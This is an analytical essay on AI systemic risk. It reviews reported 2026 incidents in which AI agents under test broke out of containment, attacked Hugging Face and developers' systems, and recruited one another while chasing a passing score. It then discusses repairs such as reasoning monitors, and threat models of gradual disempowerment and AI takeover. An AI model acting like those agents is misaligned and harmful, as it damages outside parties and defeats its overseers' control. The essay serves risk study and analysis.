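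*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for linking systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on finance links it to interactions. The break-in partly supports this criticism, because much of the harm came from agents passing on what they had found. But capability also mattered, since the internal research model was responsible for most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role.

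Hacker and colleagues also warn that many organisations may rely on one model, so that a single fault affects them all, or on different models with similar training, which may make the same mistakes. An error in a widely used model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Nothing on that scale happened in 2026, and the agents that failed in July were recruiting one another rather than making the same mistake by coincidence. The concern about similar models applies more directly to supervision. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses, and a model may overlook the same things as a related model it is meant to supervise.

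### Near misses or contained failures

The incidents led to pauses within days. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training but does not specify its extent. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

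Companies stopped their own work and published embarrassing details, which supports the more reassuring view that the industry learned from these failures. The known damage was limited, and Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to failures in model training, and says tighter controls give it "cautious optimism". Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most such incidents, but doubts this will remain true as models improve.

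Others see the incidents as a warning of something worse. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that a more capable model, or one with less oversight, could compromise infrastructure or financial systems, and calls for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. This is her personal view and goes further than METR's report.

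In July, the developer's containment failed and outsiders limited the damage. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after many of their runs had already ended for reasons METR could not establish. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. In Anthropic's malicious package incident, the public software registry removed the package after about an hour. The harm also stayed small partly because the agents were trying to get a passing score. Someone trying to destroy data could have done much more harm with the same access, so the limited damage is little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against that person.

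When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the models became less likely to attack other systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Rates from tests without safeguards are therefore a poor guide to how released products behave. But a hundredfold reduction would not lower the number of incidents if customers ran a hundred times as many agents on similar tasks. Few customers set impossible hacking tasks, but many may give agents ordinary tasks that turn out to be blocked. For example, the first message between agents that OpenAI recorded, in May, came from an agent looking for a missing file.

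Some of the later repairs address the shared weakness directly. OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment instead of patching it again, and it now requires two separate layers of network isolation for risky tests. It also extended the automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight, and METR did not examine it.

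The near-miss reading therefore fits the testing of advanced models better. The pauses are good evidence that companies will stop some work after an embarrassing failure, but weak evidence that the repaired safeguards are independent of one another. OpenAI believed on 7 July that it was safe to resume, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Outsiders could test independence better by disabling one safeguard at a time, with no real systems within reach, and checking whether the others still hold. Long pauses in testing would also leave developers knowing less about what their newest models can do.

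## The argument that many AI harms could combine into a catastrophe

A cyberattack, an engineered disease or a break-in by AI agents could do great harm without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether several AI harms could together cause such permanent ruin, even if none could alone. He calls his answer a threat model, meaning a systematic account of one way AI might lead to catastrophe. He is concerned with existential catastrophe, so a disaster from which civilisation recovered would not count, however many people it killed.

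### Three premises and three assumptions

Bales's argument has three premises:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. Interaction between the harms will make the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He tries to show only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve further study. He compares this with NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers examine failures that could happen without claiming that any of them will.

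Bales also makes three assumptions about the coming decades. No single actor will dominate the world, so governments and companies will still be able to check one another. Change will be fast, but slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools. And AI agents will not have limitless goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. These assumptions exclude the sudden AI takeover at the centre of much earlier writing on existential risk, so the argument may interest people who find a takeover far-fetched.

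Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons and accidents. It also includes changes that may be unintended, such as lower wages, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. The argument does not depend on all of them happening. In the paper, which he finished in February 2025, Bales called the cyber capabilities of language models rudimentary. The evidence for the first premise has become stronger since then, because models have taken over whole simulated company networks and AI agents have broken into real organisations during tests.

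The premise is also easy to satisfy, because almost any widely used technology causes several kinds of harm. Bales adds that accidents make things worse only if AI causes more harm than what it replaces. Self-driving cars that sometimes kill people still reduce harm if human drivers would have killed more.

### How some harms could weaken the response to others

Bales defends the second premise mainly by arguing that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with problems of any kind. The premise could also be defended one pair of harms at a time. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, or people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. Bales describes four forms of the more general mechanism.

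- **A weakened social contract.** Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest, and governments that face unrest find it harder to do anything else.
- **Exhausted capacity.** Responding to AI harms takes staff, money and attention away from other problems. Bales compares this with COVID-19, which at times left British hospitals little capacity for anything else.
- **Inaction by insulated elites.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may notice the harms less and have less reason to act, although they hold much of the power to do so.
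- **Degraded public knowledge.** If people believe false things, distrust reliable sources and cannot keep up with events, they will struggle to agree on what the problems are.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could make the total harm worse than the sum of the separate harms. Suppose that a society can do 100 units of work a year on new problems, and that three AI harms each require 40 units a year. It could handle any two of them, but all three require 120, so 20 units go undone. If each undone unit lowers the next year's capacity by half a unit, because unsolved problems exhaust staff and reduce trust, the shortfall grows by half every year, from 20 to 30, 45 and 67.5, and more than half of the work goes undone in the fourth year.

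Now suppose that each undone unit also leads people to add 0.7 units of new capacity, for example by hiring staff or passing better laws. The shortfall then shrinks by a fifth every year, from 20 to 16, 12.8 and about 10. The harms are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether society adds capacity faster than it loses it.

Bales accepts that learning can happen. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might encourage regulation that also reduces other harms, and that governments might use AI to increase their own capacity. He sets these possibilities aside to study cases in which things go badly. That is a reasonable way to build a threat model, but it leaves open whether wear or learning is faster in practice. Evidence on persuasion, employment and institutions is relevant to that question.

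### Persuasion and public knowledge

In early 2025 Bales judged that language models wrote text roughly as persuasive as people did, and that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. In December 2025, Hackenburg and co-authors reported larger experiments in *Science*, three in all, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The researchers used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

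The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports Bales's concern that AI could spread false beliefs, but not his suggestion that personal targeting might make disinformation much more effective.

In a *Nature* study published the same month, Lin and co-authors tested how conversations with AI models about real elections affected voters. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland in 2025, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

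These are large effects, but the participants had agreed to talk to a model about politics. A voter at home can close the chat, and opposing campaigns can use similar models. Bales also cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and co-authors as evidence that AI is persuasive, but it shows that AI persuasion can correct false beliefs too. In the experiment, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

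The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can change people's minds, but they only weakly support the claim that it has degraded public knowledge. None of them tested whether a community became worse at solving a shared problem, which would have to be shown to support the second premise.

### Jobs and the social contract

The best early evidence that AI is harming employment concerns young workers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. Employment of older people in the same occupations had stayed steady or grown.

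In a 2025 Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects of more than 1% in either direction up to 2024. The two findings can both be true, because a loss among young workers hardly changes the average for all workers. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce the total by about 1%.

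AI can also narrow gaps between workers. In a study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most. Bales mentions that AI could raise demand for human work or create new tasks, but adds that workers might still suffer for some years while they learned new skills.

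The step from lost jobs to a weaker state is less certain. Bales draws on the historian Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As he summarises their accounts, inequality makes more people compete for elite positions, and those who fail may try to overthrow the existing elite with support from a discontented public. If this theory is right, educated young people who cannot start the careers they expected are the group to watch.

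Studies across countries disagree about how much inequality matters. In 1996 Alesina and Perotti found that greater inequality went with greater political instability in data from 71 countries. A year later Posner argued that average income mattered more than equality. If Posner is right, an AI boom that made most people richer could stabilise a country even while inequality rose. Many steps also lie between a shortage of junior programming jobs and a government that cannot collect taxes or respond to an epidemic, and the evidence so far supports only the early ones.

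### How institutions have responded

The AI incidents of 2026 gave institutions several chances to learn. One accident, the break-in at Hugging Face, prompted pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that could reduce other harms. But OpenAI had not acted effectively on its own earlier warnings, and it learned much faster once the failure was public and had an outside victim.

Canada and the European Commission also largely recovered within a month from the suspected AI-assisted attacks of late 2026. Neither attack seems to have exhausted the staff who responded. But both were modest, and the exhaustion Bales describes would come from many large harms in the same period.

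Legislation has been slower and more contested. California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI in September 2024 and a year later signed a narrower one, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governments clearly have the capacity to respond, but different parts of the same government can use it against one another.

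These cases suggest that learning works best when a harm is sudden, visible and easy to trace to someone. Falling wages, weaker trust and growing dependence on AI have none of these features, and they may never produce an event that forces a company to explain itself or a legislature to vote. Bales's second premise is therefore more plausible for slow harms than for accidents and attacks.

Inaction by elites has the least direct support of the four forms of his mechanism. Money protects people from only some AI harms, since a private hospital uses the same electricity grid and software as a public one, and an epidemic can enter a gated community. Elites may have a stronger reason for inaction if they own shares in the companies that profit from AI, and this reason could apply even if they know about the harm.

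### Slow accumulation and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Accumulative risk fits the earlier model of stresses and triggers, with AI causing many of the stresses.

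Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

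The scenario explains the mechanism clearly, but its many details make it less likely, because all of them have to come true together. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. Other combinations of harms could also lead to a collapse, so doubts about this scenario do not refute the general hypothesis.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a crisis could spread quickly, but it does little to show that nobody could recover from it. Economies recovered from the pandemic, and some of the same connections helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines within about a year. The argument for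 a permanent collapse still needs a reason why survivors could not rebuild over decades or centuries.

### Losing influence without a crisis

A society could also lose control of its future while appearing to prosper. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed its owner.

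The argument starts from two things that keep institutions working in people's interest. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work, that reason would disappear, and deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

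Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove existing limits on businesses, states and culture. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Ordinary people therefore earn and spend most of the money, so businesses have to serve them. States depend on people to pay taxes and to work as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities.

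Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. The economy, culture and the state may also fail to correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect consumers, but citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their work. They call this a shifted burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on politics.

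| | Bales's polycrisis | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Harms that weaken society's response | Disruptions that weaken resilience | Reliance on AI in place of people |
| Need for a sudden trigger | Not always | Yes | No |
| End state | Lasting concentration of power, loss of control to AI, or AI takeover | Collapse without recovery | People permanently lose influence, perhaps amid economic growth |

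The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tax their citizens little. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. Political scientists dispute how general the pattern is. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that rising resource wealth had not made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are already strong when the government starts to need its citizens less.

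The treatment of pensioners is another difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies serve them well because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who love them, pay for them and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, there would be no group of workers like this to protect everyone else. We have no example of a state in that position, so the evidence from oil states and pensioners can't settle the question.

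Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring disempowerment partly by labour's share of the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.8% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Much of the decline came before chatbots existed, so trade, market power and older kinds of automation may explain more of it than AI does. Labour's share alone cannot show why workers are receiving less of what the economy produces.

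Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes a more specific chain of events. Fast AI systems make human deliberation seem too slow, so institutions delegate more decisions to them. People then lose the skills to make those decisions themselves, and eventually cannot challenge the decisions AI makes.

There is some evidence for the loss of skill. A 2025 study of four Polish medical centres examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors could still notice it and start practising again. There is no comparable evidence for the last step in Sahoo's chain,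 in which people can no longer object.

A different objection is that the argument overrates present institutions. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the framework depends on how well institutions serve people today. If they already serve people badly, we should expect elections and markets to do less to correct the effects of AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that present systems satisfy human preferences only in part. Their argument still works if that part is worth keeping, but it becomes harder to say how much of a future loss AI would have caused.

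### Whether people would resist

People will probably resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those replaced by earlier machines. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI.

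The criticism is fair about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries in her model, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, while AI-assisted police could stop protests before they became effective, though they do not show that this would work everywhere.

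The historical evidence that people resist is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and full automation would remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while people can still withhold work that matters.

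Differences between countries may be a better reason for hope. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global, permanent loss of human influence, but Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their laws and economies differ. One country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible. Disempowerment would spread to that country only if countries run largely by AI outcompeted it or forced it to follow. This is plausible in war but much less clear in education, health or local government.

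Evidence that people will resist does not show that their resistance will make society safer, because resistance could itself cause serious harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before such AI arrives. People who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost from it might form opposing political blocs and come into violent conflict. That would make a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it would also be a crisis of the kind Bales describes.

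### Can the argument fail a test?

An argument that only claims plausibility is hard to refute, because growing AI harms seem to support it, while a lack of growth may only mean that the catastrophe is further away. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that her hypothesis is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity reflects reality, and that researchers should monitor how disruptions combine and look for critical thresholds. She does not say where those thresholds are, so the research she proposes has not yet produced a test of her hypothesis.

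The separate premises are easier to test than the whole argument. If interaction matters as Bales believes, places hit by several AI harms should become worse at unrelated tasks, such as running vaccination campaigns or repairing roads, than similar places hit by one. Their backlogs should grow, and each recovery should take longer than the last. Stable performance after repeated shocks would count against the second premise. A useful test of gradual disempowerment would be whether a state that came to rely on taxes from AI companies still responded to voters as well as before.

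### From severe harm to permanent loss

The third premise is the weakest. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity from existential ones, which permanently prevent recovery. They count mass unemployment, crippled infrastructure and the failure of democratic institutions among harms that generally allow recovery. They also report that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation has been judged possible but extremely unlikely. Most of the harms on Bales's list could therefore occur, interact and cause terrible suffering without making his conclusion true.

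Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each step in a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence. They also treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate explanations. To show permanent disempowerment, for instance, an author has to explain both why people handed over decisions and why they could never take them back.

Bales describes three main routes to catastrophe. In the first, unequal access to AI, automated armies and surveillance let a few people or states gain and keep extreme power. In the second, competition leads institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems, which pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as economic output. In the third, AI deliberately takes over. He thinks a takeover would be easier in a society weakened by other harms, because an AI system might start with more power and people would be less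 able to stop it.

All three depart from Bales's starting assumptions. Extreme concentration of power conflicts with his assumption that no actor dominates, and a takeover needs AI more ambitious than the agents he first assumed. Bales says that the assumptions describe only the starting point. That is consistent, but he then needs to explain, for the third premise, how the world would leave those relatively safe conditions. The state's role creates a similar tension, because the state is too weak to solve problems in one part of the argument and strong enough to control everyone in another. Bales suggests that some states might weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup and then become powerful. Either is possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

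The strength of the argument depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first premise has a 90% chance of being true, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 5% chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is then about 2%. Reasonable people might put the third anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, which would put the total anywhere from less than 0.05% to 9%. Better evidence about jobs or persuasion would hardly narrow that range. The most useful evidence would be about permanence, such as how long extreme concentrations of power have lasted and what ended them.

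Permanence is possible. Past dictatorships were limited by soldiers who might change sides and rulers who grew old, and AI might weaken the first of those limits. Bales claims only that the danger is worth studying, and a 2% chance of losing humanity's future would be reason enough to study it.

He mentions only in a footnote that a society weakened by AI might be less able to survive another disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. This route needs fewer new assumptions than the others, because both hazards already exist and AI would only have to reduce society's ability to prevent or contain them. A health service that had spent years recovering from cyberattacks, for example, would have fewer staff and less money when a new disease arrived. That could turn a manageable outbreak into a global one, though the result might still fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

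## Methods for mapping how risks interact

Analysts who study combined risks want to know how the risks interact, whether changed conditions have made an old hazard worse, and what could trigger a crisis. No single method answers all three questions. Nearly all the methods rely on expert opinion, because disasters that involve several systems are too rare to provide much data.

### Horizon scanning and scenarios

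Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Analysts collect a large number of possible developments from research papers, news and experts' suggestions, then narrow them to a short list of those worth watching. Many scans use the Delphi technique, in which experts score each item anonymously, see how others scored it, and then score it again. The resulting list can show that the conditions around a hazard are changing, but not how the items on it affect one another.

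Few groups have gone back to check their lists of emerging issues. In 2009, conservation scientists chose 15 such issues. Ten years later, reviewers judged that five of them, including microplastic pollution, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record, although some of the reviewers had helped choose the issues, and this kind of review doesn't count issues that the original list missed.

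A scenario describes one possible future. People who write scenarios without a set method tend to produce variations on the present. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, is a way to avoid this. The analyst lists the main factors and the states each could take, then forms every combination, so six factors with four states each give 4,096 combinations. The analyst then removes every combination that contains two incompatible states, such as a worldwide ban on a technology and its use in every hospital.

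The remaining futures have no obvious contradictions. But the method treats each pair of states as either possible or impossible, so it cannot represent the more common case where one development makes another somewhat more likely.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers developed fault trees and event trees for missiles and nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes, while an event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next.

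Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders enter a company's network five times a year, monitoring misses 20% of intrusions, and backups fail 10% of the time. An event tree multiplies these figures to estimate how often the company loses its data, which is 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. A fault tree can explain the 10% backup failure rate. If the backup is out of date 4% of the time and within the intruder's reach 6.25% of the time, and either problem makes it fail, the failure rate is 1 − (0.96 × 0.9375), or 10%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes using fault trees in this way to supply the failure rates of the safety systems in an event tree.

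Both kinds of tree need a list of causes and a probability for each. An event tree begins with a trigger, so these methods handle triggers well, provided somebody has listed them. They handle interaction badly if the analyst assumes that failures are independent and misses a shared weakness, such as one stolen password that gives control of both the monitoring and the backup.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two related methods, as applied to AI, that concentrate on safeguards. A bow-tie diagram shows one unwanted event in the middle, its causes and preventive measures on the left, and its effects and the measures that could limit them on the right. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis to look for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system. It suits cases like Anthropic's test incidents, where an open connection and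 mistaken instructions made each other more dangerous.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. The earlier example of a stress that made two hazards more likely was a small Bayesian network, with an arrow from the stress to each hazard. Analysts can also work backwards, estimating the probability of the stress once a hazard has struck, which makes the method useful for judging whether conditions have changed.

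A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no effect with five direct yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination of causes. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops. To include the feedback between full hospitals and a growing outbreak, an analyst has to divide time into steps, so that this week's outbreak fills the hospitals, which worsens next week's outbreak.

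### From cross-impact analysis to cross-impact balances

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 for a promotional board game about the future. Experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, and then how much each event would change the probability of the others. A computer picks an event at random, simulates whether it happens, adjusts the remaining probabilities and moves on to the next. After many runs, the results show how often each event occurs when the interactions are included.

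Experts find it hard to give these probabilities consistently. Suppose they give event A a 20% probability and event B a 30% probability, rising to 60% if A happens. Many experts will not have thought about whether the 30% already allows for the possibility of A. If it does, it needs no adjustment. If it is the probability of B without A, the overall probability of B is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%.

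*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a version that Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001 to avoid such difficulties. The method needs no probabilities. The analyst chooses a few factors, gives each two or more possible states, and asks experts to score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other, usually from −3 to +3.

A scenario consists of one state for each factor. For each state a factor could take, the analyst adds up the influences from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is self-consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one it is in. Weimer-Jehle's example concerns five people who influence each other's opinions, each of whom can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are self-consistent. In both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, have matching opinions,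 although neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal indirect links between factors.

### A small example with three factors

The ability to carry out cyberattacks might spread fast or slowly, organisations might rely heavily or only a little on a few large providers, and patching might keep up with new flaws or lag behind. All the scores in this example are invented.

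Each row of the table shows how one state influences the others. Fast spread favours lagging patches by 2, because attackers find flaws faster than staff can fix them. It also favours high reliance by 1, because small organisations buy protection from large providers. High reliance favours good patching by 1, because one provider can update all its customers. Lagging patches favour fast spread by 1, because people who share attack tools gain from easy targets. The opposite states have the same effects with the signs reversed.

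| | Fast spread | Slow spread | High reliance | Low reliance | Patching keeps up | Patching lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast spread | – | – | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Slow spread | – | – | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| High reliance | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Low reliance | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Patching keeps up | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Patching lags | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The combination of fast spread, high reliance and lagging patches is self-consistent because each state has the highest total for its factor. Lagging patches, for example, receive +2 from fast spread and −1 from high reliance, a total of +1, compared with −1 for patching that keeps up, so patching stays behind. The same check for all eight combinations gives this result.

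| Spread | Reliance | Patching | Factors under pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | High | Lags | None |
| Fast | High | Keeps up | Spread and patching |
| Fast | Low | Lags | Reliance |
| Fast | Low | Keeps up | All three |
| Slow | High | Lags | All three |
| Slow | High | Keeps up | Reliance |
| Slow | Low | Lags | Spread and patching |
| Slow | Low | Keeps up | None |

If the scores are right, fast spread and lagging patches sustain each other, and the help that large providers give with patching is too weak to break the loop. If high reliance favoured good patching by 3 instead of 1, with low reliance still having the opposite effect, no combination would be self-consistent. The system would instead cycle. Fast spread would increase reliance, reliance would improve patching, good patching would slow the spread, and slow spread would reduce reliance until patching lagged again.

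The example doesn't assign probabilities to the two self-consistent combinations. It also doesn't rule out the other six, since a society can stay under pressure to change for years. It doesn't measure harm, and its result depends entirely on made-up scores. Scores from real experts would be better informed, but the same limits would apply.

Analysts often also ask where an inconsistent combination would move, which depends on the rule they choose. Suppose a system starts with fast spread, low reliance and good patching. If all three factors change at once, the result is slow spread, high reliance and lagging patches, and the next step leads back to the start. If only the factor under the most pressure changes at each step, patching falls behind first, reliance then rises, and the system settles at fast spread, high reliance and lagging patches. Weimer-Jehle describes four such rules. The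 self-consistent combinations are the same under all four, but the number of starting points that lead to each can differ.

### Diagrams of domino effects and feedbacks

The Cascade Institute uses diagrams that need no scores. The analyst draws the stresses, triggers and crises in several systems as labelled shapes and connects them with arrows from cause to effect. Lawrence and colleagues explain how to draw two kinds. A domino diagram shows events in time order from left to right, so its arrows never point backwards. A feedback diagram arranges causes and effects in loops to show how a crisis can worsen itself. Analysts can base an arrow on data, published studies, surveys or their own intuition. Lawrence and colleagues advise against showing more than 12 elements at once.

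One example diagram starts with more frequent contact between people and animals, which led to a virus passing between them. Rapid travel turned this into a pandemic, the pandemic disrupted supply chains, and the disruption contributed to inflation. The diagram then continues to bank failures and a global financial crisis, which are presented as events that could still happen. Readers have to notice that these last arrows are forecasts, while the earlier ones explain past events.

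Lawrence and colleagues suggest starting with the elements with the most outgoing arrows, which may be good places to intervene, and those with the most incoming arrows, which may be the most vulnerable. But the number of arrows depends on how the analyst divides events into elements. If the analyst splits "supply disruption" into "closed factories" and "delayed ships", the pandemic gains an outgoing arrow even though the events are the same.

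Arrows also don't show whether causes work separately or only together, which an analyst must specify in a fault tree. Lawrence and colleagues recognise this problem. Their feedback diagrams also show only loops that make matters worse, and almost any system will look close to disaster if stabilising loops are left out. They say others can include these loops.

### Which method answers which question

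| Method | How risks interact | Effect of changed conditions | What could trigger a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | No | Yes, it finds the changes but doesn't measure their effect | Sometimes names candidates |
| Morphological analysis | Only which states are incompatible | Describes different conditions | No |
| Fault and event trees | Within one type of accident | Yes, if new probabilities are available | Yes, for listed triggers |
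| Bayesian networks | Yes, but feedback needs time steps | Yes | Gives probabilities for listed triggers |
| Cross-impact analysis | Yes, between pairs of events | Partly | Partly, if triggers are on the list |
| Cross-impact balances | Yes, including indirect links | Yes, by changing a state or a score | No |
| Domino and feedback diagrams | Direction but not strength | Shows which stresses matter | Names triggers but not their timing |

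None of these methods can show how close a system is to a threshold. Estimating that would require measuring the system itself, for example how fast it recovers from small disturbances.

The methods work better together. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries and advises against relying on any one of them. For the three factors above, a horizon scan might identify providers' market share as worth including, a cross-impact balance might reveal the loop between spread and patching, and an event tree could then estimate the damage from one attack.

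### Published maps of global risks

The best-known map of how risks interact comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on an August and September 2025 survey of more than 1,300 experts about 33 risks. Inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running, followed by economic downturn. The experts ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years but 5th over the next ten, the sharpest rise of any risk.

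The map records which risks people think are connected. Its 33 risks form 528 pairs, and few respondents can have thought carefully about most of them. Lawrence and colleagues object that such maps show static correlations without explaining how one risk affects another or how the relationship changes over time. The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) adds that annual risk reports mix sudden events with long-term processes, and possible dangers with current crises.

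The rankings may also follow the news. Only four of the top ten risks in the Forum's 2023 report were in the top ten a year later, which Lawrence and colleagues suggest may reflect people's tendency to name whatever comes most easily to mind. Real changes in the world could justify some of this turnover, but slow processes such as inequality should not rise and fall so quickly. The latest survey closed nearly ten months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was limited, so the incident doesn't prove the 30th place wrong, but the next ranking will probably be higher whether or not the danger has grown.

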